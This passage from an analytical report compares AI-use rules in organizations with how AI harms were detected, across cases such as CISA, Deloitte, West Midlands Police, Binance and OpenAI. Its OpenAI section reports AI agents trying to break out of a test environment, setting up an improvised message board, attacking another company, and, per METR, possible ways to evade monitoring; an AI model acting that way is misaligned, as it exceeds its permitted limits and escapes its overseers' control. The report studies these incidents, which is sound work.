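MeriTalk reported that CISA and Politico's sources disagree about dates. CISA says Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. The sources say the warnings came as late as the first week of August. If they are right, he used it for two or three weeks longer than CISA acknowledges. A log of when each exception began and ended would resolve the disagreement.

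CISA has announced no change to its rule, and a spokeswoman said that it still blocks ChatGPT by default. The block limited how many people could leak documents this way. But those with an exception could upload a file without anyone checking it first, so for them the rule was default-permit with automatic later review. The office that granted the exception was in a weak position to refuse it, because it worked for the applicant, who ran the agency.

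Leaks of marked documents are about the easiest AI harm to detect, because software can search outgoing text for the marking. That search would miss a claimant's medical history if a caseworker paraphrased it in a chatbot, because the paraphrase would have no marking.

### Invented facts in official documents

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers. Deloitte's team used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department had licensed and hosted in its own cloud account, according to *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. This kept the text in a system under the department's control, which addressed the risk that worried Samsung, but it did not protect against invented references.

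The department published the 273-page report on 4 July 2025 (City AM, *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*). The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen false references and alerted the media.

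The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the problem from a journalist. Emails it released include a media enquiry about a welfare academic's concerns, which listed works that the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. On 27 August the department passed on a further query about court cases. Detection therefore took between four and eight weeks from publication.

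Deloitte's corrected version appeared on 3 October, and the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee for the $290,000 report, according to Fortune (2025). The new version disclosed the AI tool. If the first version had done so, the department's staff would have had a reason to check the references before publishing them.

If the report had 150 references and each took three minutes to look up, one person could have checked them all in a working day. It would have been harder to judge whether the AI had summarized a real source fairly. Invented references are easy to notice because anyone can search for a book and fail to find it, so they probably make up a larger share of published AI errors than of all AI errors.

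West Midlands Police advised a safety group in Birmingham, England, on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Villa Park on 6 November 2025. The police report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The authorities kept the Maccabi fans out, which affected thousands of supporters.

The force's rule on AI is unclear. Staff evidently had access to Microsoft Copilot, because the force later suspended it, but this doesn't show whether anyone had approved it for intelligence work. The case is therefore poor evidence for or against either default, but better evidence about how harm is detected.

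Members of Parliament asked where the West Ham match had come from. Chief Constable Craig Guildford appeared before them on 1 December and 6 January and repeatedly denied that AI was involved, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported. He then learned that the match came from Copilot while preparing for an official inspection, according to the letter reproduced in Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026).

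Outsiders knew the claim was doubtful well before the force learned that the error came from an AI tool. The force made that connection more than two months after the match.

The inspectorate's preliminary review blamed confirmation bias as well as AI, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. Officers who already favored keeping the fans out had less reason to question a match that supported their view, and they might have recommended the ban without it.

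Human review of AI output is a common safeguard, but reviewers tend to catch the errors that contradict their opinions and miss those that agree with them. A caseworker who already suspects a claimant of hiding income, for example, is less likely to question a spouse that the AI invented.

The force apologized and suspended the tool, according to OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). In August 2026 the police watchdog said it was investigating the conduct of three officers, a staff member and Guildford, who had by then left the force (IOPC (2026)).

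### Binance's internal AI tool

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026 to thieves who had used one of its own AI tools. Since a breach in 2019, Binance had followed a "zero-trust" security framework, which keeps departments separate and is in principle default-deny for access. But the exchange loosened some permissions during its 2026 push to adopt AI, co-chief executive Yi He said in EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026).

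Binance's investigation traced the attack over five months. The main steps appear in Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

- In June, an engineer trying to set up an AI coding assistant installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for managing software. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. The attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.
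- In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to get into the systems of two more engineers. There they found a credential that let them run their own programs on Binance's infrastructure.
- On 29 October, they reached the service that authorizes transfers and moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes.

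Binance noticed the abnormal transfers itself. Tether and Circle, which issue digital tokens tied to the dollar, froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss, had been frozen or intercepted.

The thieves drained the wallets in about 20 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026), but smaller transfers continued for almost four hours. Binance had suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had created authorizations that worked outside the normal withdrawal system, and the exchange had to invent a procedure for revoking them. An organization that relies on being able to switch something off should test beforehand that it can.

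The most important period for later review was the nine days between 20 and 29 October, when the attackers had used the AI tool but had not yet stolen anything. The case closely resembles the six cyber security agencies' hypothetical example of a purchasing agent, in which anyone who breaks into the agent gains its broad access.

Yi He has said that overly broad access, granted when Binance introduced its internal AI tools, may have contributed to the breach, but the exchange has not established the final technical cause, according to InternetUA's *Криптобіржа Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have found another route.

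Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and the wallet systems, and it is limiting staff access to the information their jobs require. It has also invited three outside companies to audit its security. Seven employees failed simulated phishing and similar tests after the theft, and each received a serious warning that a second failure could lead to dismissal.

The warnings may make people more careful, but they may also make someone who has clicked on a bad link slower to admit it. The engineer who downloaded the coding test was looking for another job, and so already had a reason not to ask the security team whether it looked safe.

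### AI companies and their own unreleased models

AI companies use their new models before anyone else can. At that stage the same company supplies, approves and uses the model, and there are no customers to complain about it.

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during an evaluation of hacking ability. An internal model was largely responsible, according to Fortune (2026). The agents were supposed to stay in a controlled test environment, which is a technical form of default-deny rule, but they had earlier tried to break out of it and hack their way across OpenAI's network.

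OpenAI had some warning, because it discovered that the agents had set up an improvised message board, but it didn't shut down the evaluation or pause training. A message board does no damage by itself, and staff may not have understood what it meant. Still, the failure was partly in how OpenAI responded, as it was at Fisher-Price, which never did the research its safety committee asked for.

The incident also complicates the case for prior approval, because an agent that can take actions, unlike a tool that only summarizes old files, can do harm while it is being tested. Its evaluators therefore need the same containment and monitoring as its eventual users.

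Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated for OpenAI, but they had only six days on site and no access to the internal model. OpenAI limited them to the Hugging Face attack, so they did not examine the agents' earlier escape attempts or the company's response after the discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how much sooner OpenAI could have acted. METR has separately reported several ways an agent could evade the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

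Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that view, since the damage reached another company even though no model had been released.

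A decision not to release a model is a default-deny rule for customers only. Employees may still use the model every day unless the company requires separate approval for internal use. Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by the public, but it also leaves far fewer people able to notice its faults.

### What published incidents leave out

Harms that someone catches early rarely become public. Binance's June infection would probably have stayed private if the theft had not followed. CISA's warnings became news only because officials talked to a reporter and the agency's head had triggered them. Other employees had exceptions too, but it is not public whether any of them uploaded sensitive files.

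Public reports distort the picture of who notices harm, because errors caught by outsiders are more likely to become public. Suppose staff make 100 serious errors with AI in a year, and colleagues catch 90 of them while outsiders catch ten. If one in 50 of the errors caught by colleagues becomes public, and half of those caught by outsiders, newspapers will report about two errors that colleagues caught and five that outsiders caught. Readers would conclude that outsiders catch most errors, although colleagues caught nine out of ten.

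Published cases also leave out slow harms. Each case so far was discovered at a particular moment, such as when an alarm went off or when Rudge could not find a reference. A model that plays down women's needs in thousands of summaries provides no such moment. Staff have also used chatbots widely only since about 2023, and slow harms can take years to recognize. Rofecoxib was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it. An AI harm that began in 2023 and took as long to recognize would come to light in 2028.

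When an organization refuses a useful tool, there is no incident to report. The match Copilot invented was already well known when West Midlands Police suspended the tool, but nobody will publish a report on the hours officers lose without it. Someone who decides on AI rules by reading about incidents will therefore see the harm from approving bad tools but almost none of the harm from rejecting good ones.

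Incident databases do not solve these problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards, with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) dates from June 2026, three years after the leak, so a count by date of entry would put the incident in the wrong year. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes Binance using AI to stop fraud, so a count of entries would mix harms with benefits.

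The Samsung entry also calls the leak an example of "unregulated employee use", although the company had first banned ChatGPT and then allowed it. Anyone using such summaries to compare default-permit with default-deny would put the case in the wrong group. An employer could build a better record by noting the rule in force, the number of uses and the time to detection for every mistake, including those a colleague caught the same day.

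### The cases by type of harm

The table adds the Victorian child protection case, where a legal officer noticed signs of AI in a court report.

| Case | Rule in force | Type of harm | Who noticed | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | ChatGPT allowed after an earlier ban | Data leak | The company | Within about three weeks |
| CISA, 2025 | Blocked by default, with exceptions | Data leak | Security software | Probably within minutes |
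| Victorian child protection | No rule on such tools | Data leak and a misread fact | A legal officer in the department | About a week after the report went to court |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Tool licensed by the client department | Invented references and quotation | An outside academic | Four to eight weeks after publication |
| West Midlands Police, 2025 | Copilot available; approval unclear | Invented football match | MPs questioned it, and the force traced it to Copilot | More than two months after the ban took effect |
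| Binance, 2026 | Restricted access, loosened for AI | Theft through an internal AI tool | The company | During the theft, nine days after the attackers used the tool |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents confined to a test environment | Attack on another company | OpenAI found an early sign | Unclear; the evaluation continued after the sign |

Organizations or their software noticed leaks within weeks at most. False statements in published or official documents took longer to draw objections, which usually came from people outside the organization. The type of harm seems to explain this difference better than the employer's rule does, since leaks came to light quickly both at Samsung, which allowed ChatGPT, and at CISA, which blocked it. The pattern is weak because it rests on seven cases, all of them newsworthy, and it would be worth checking against the internal records of organizations whose mistakes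 never reached a newspaper.
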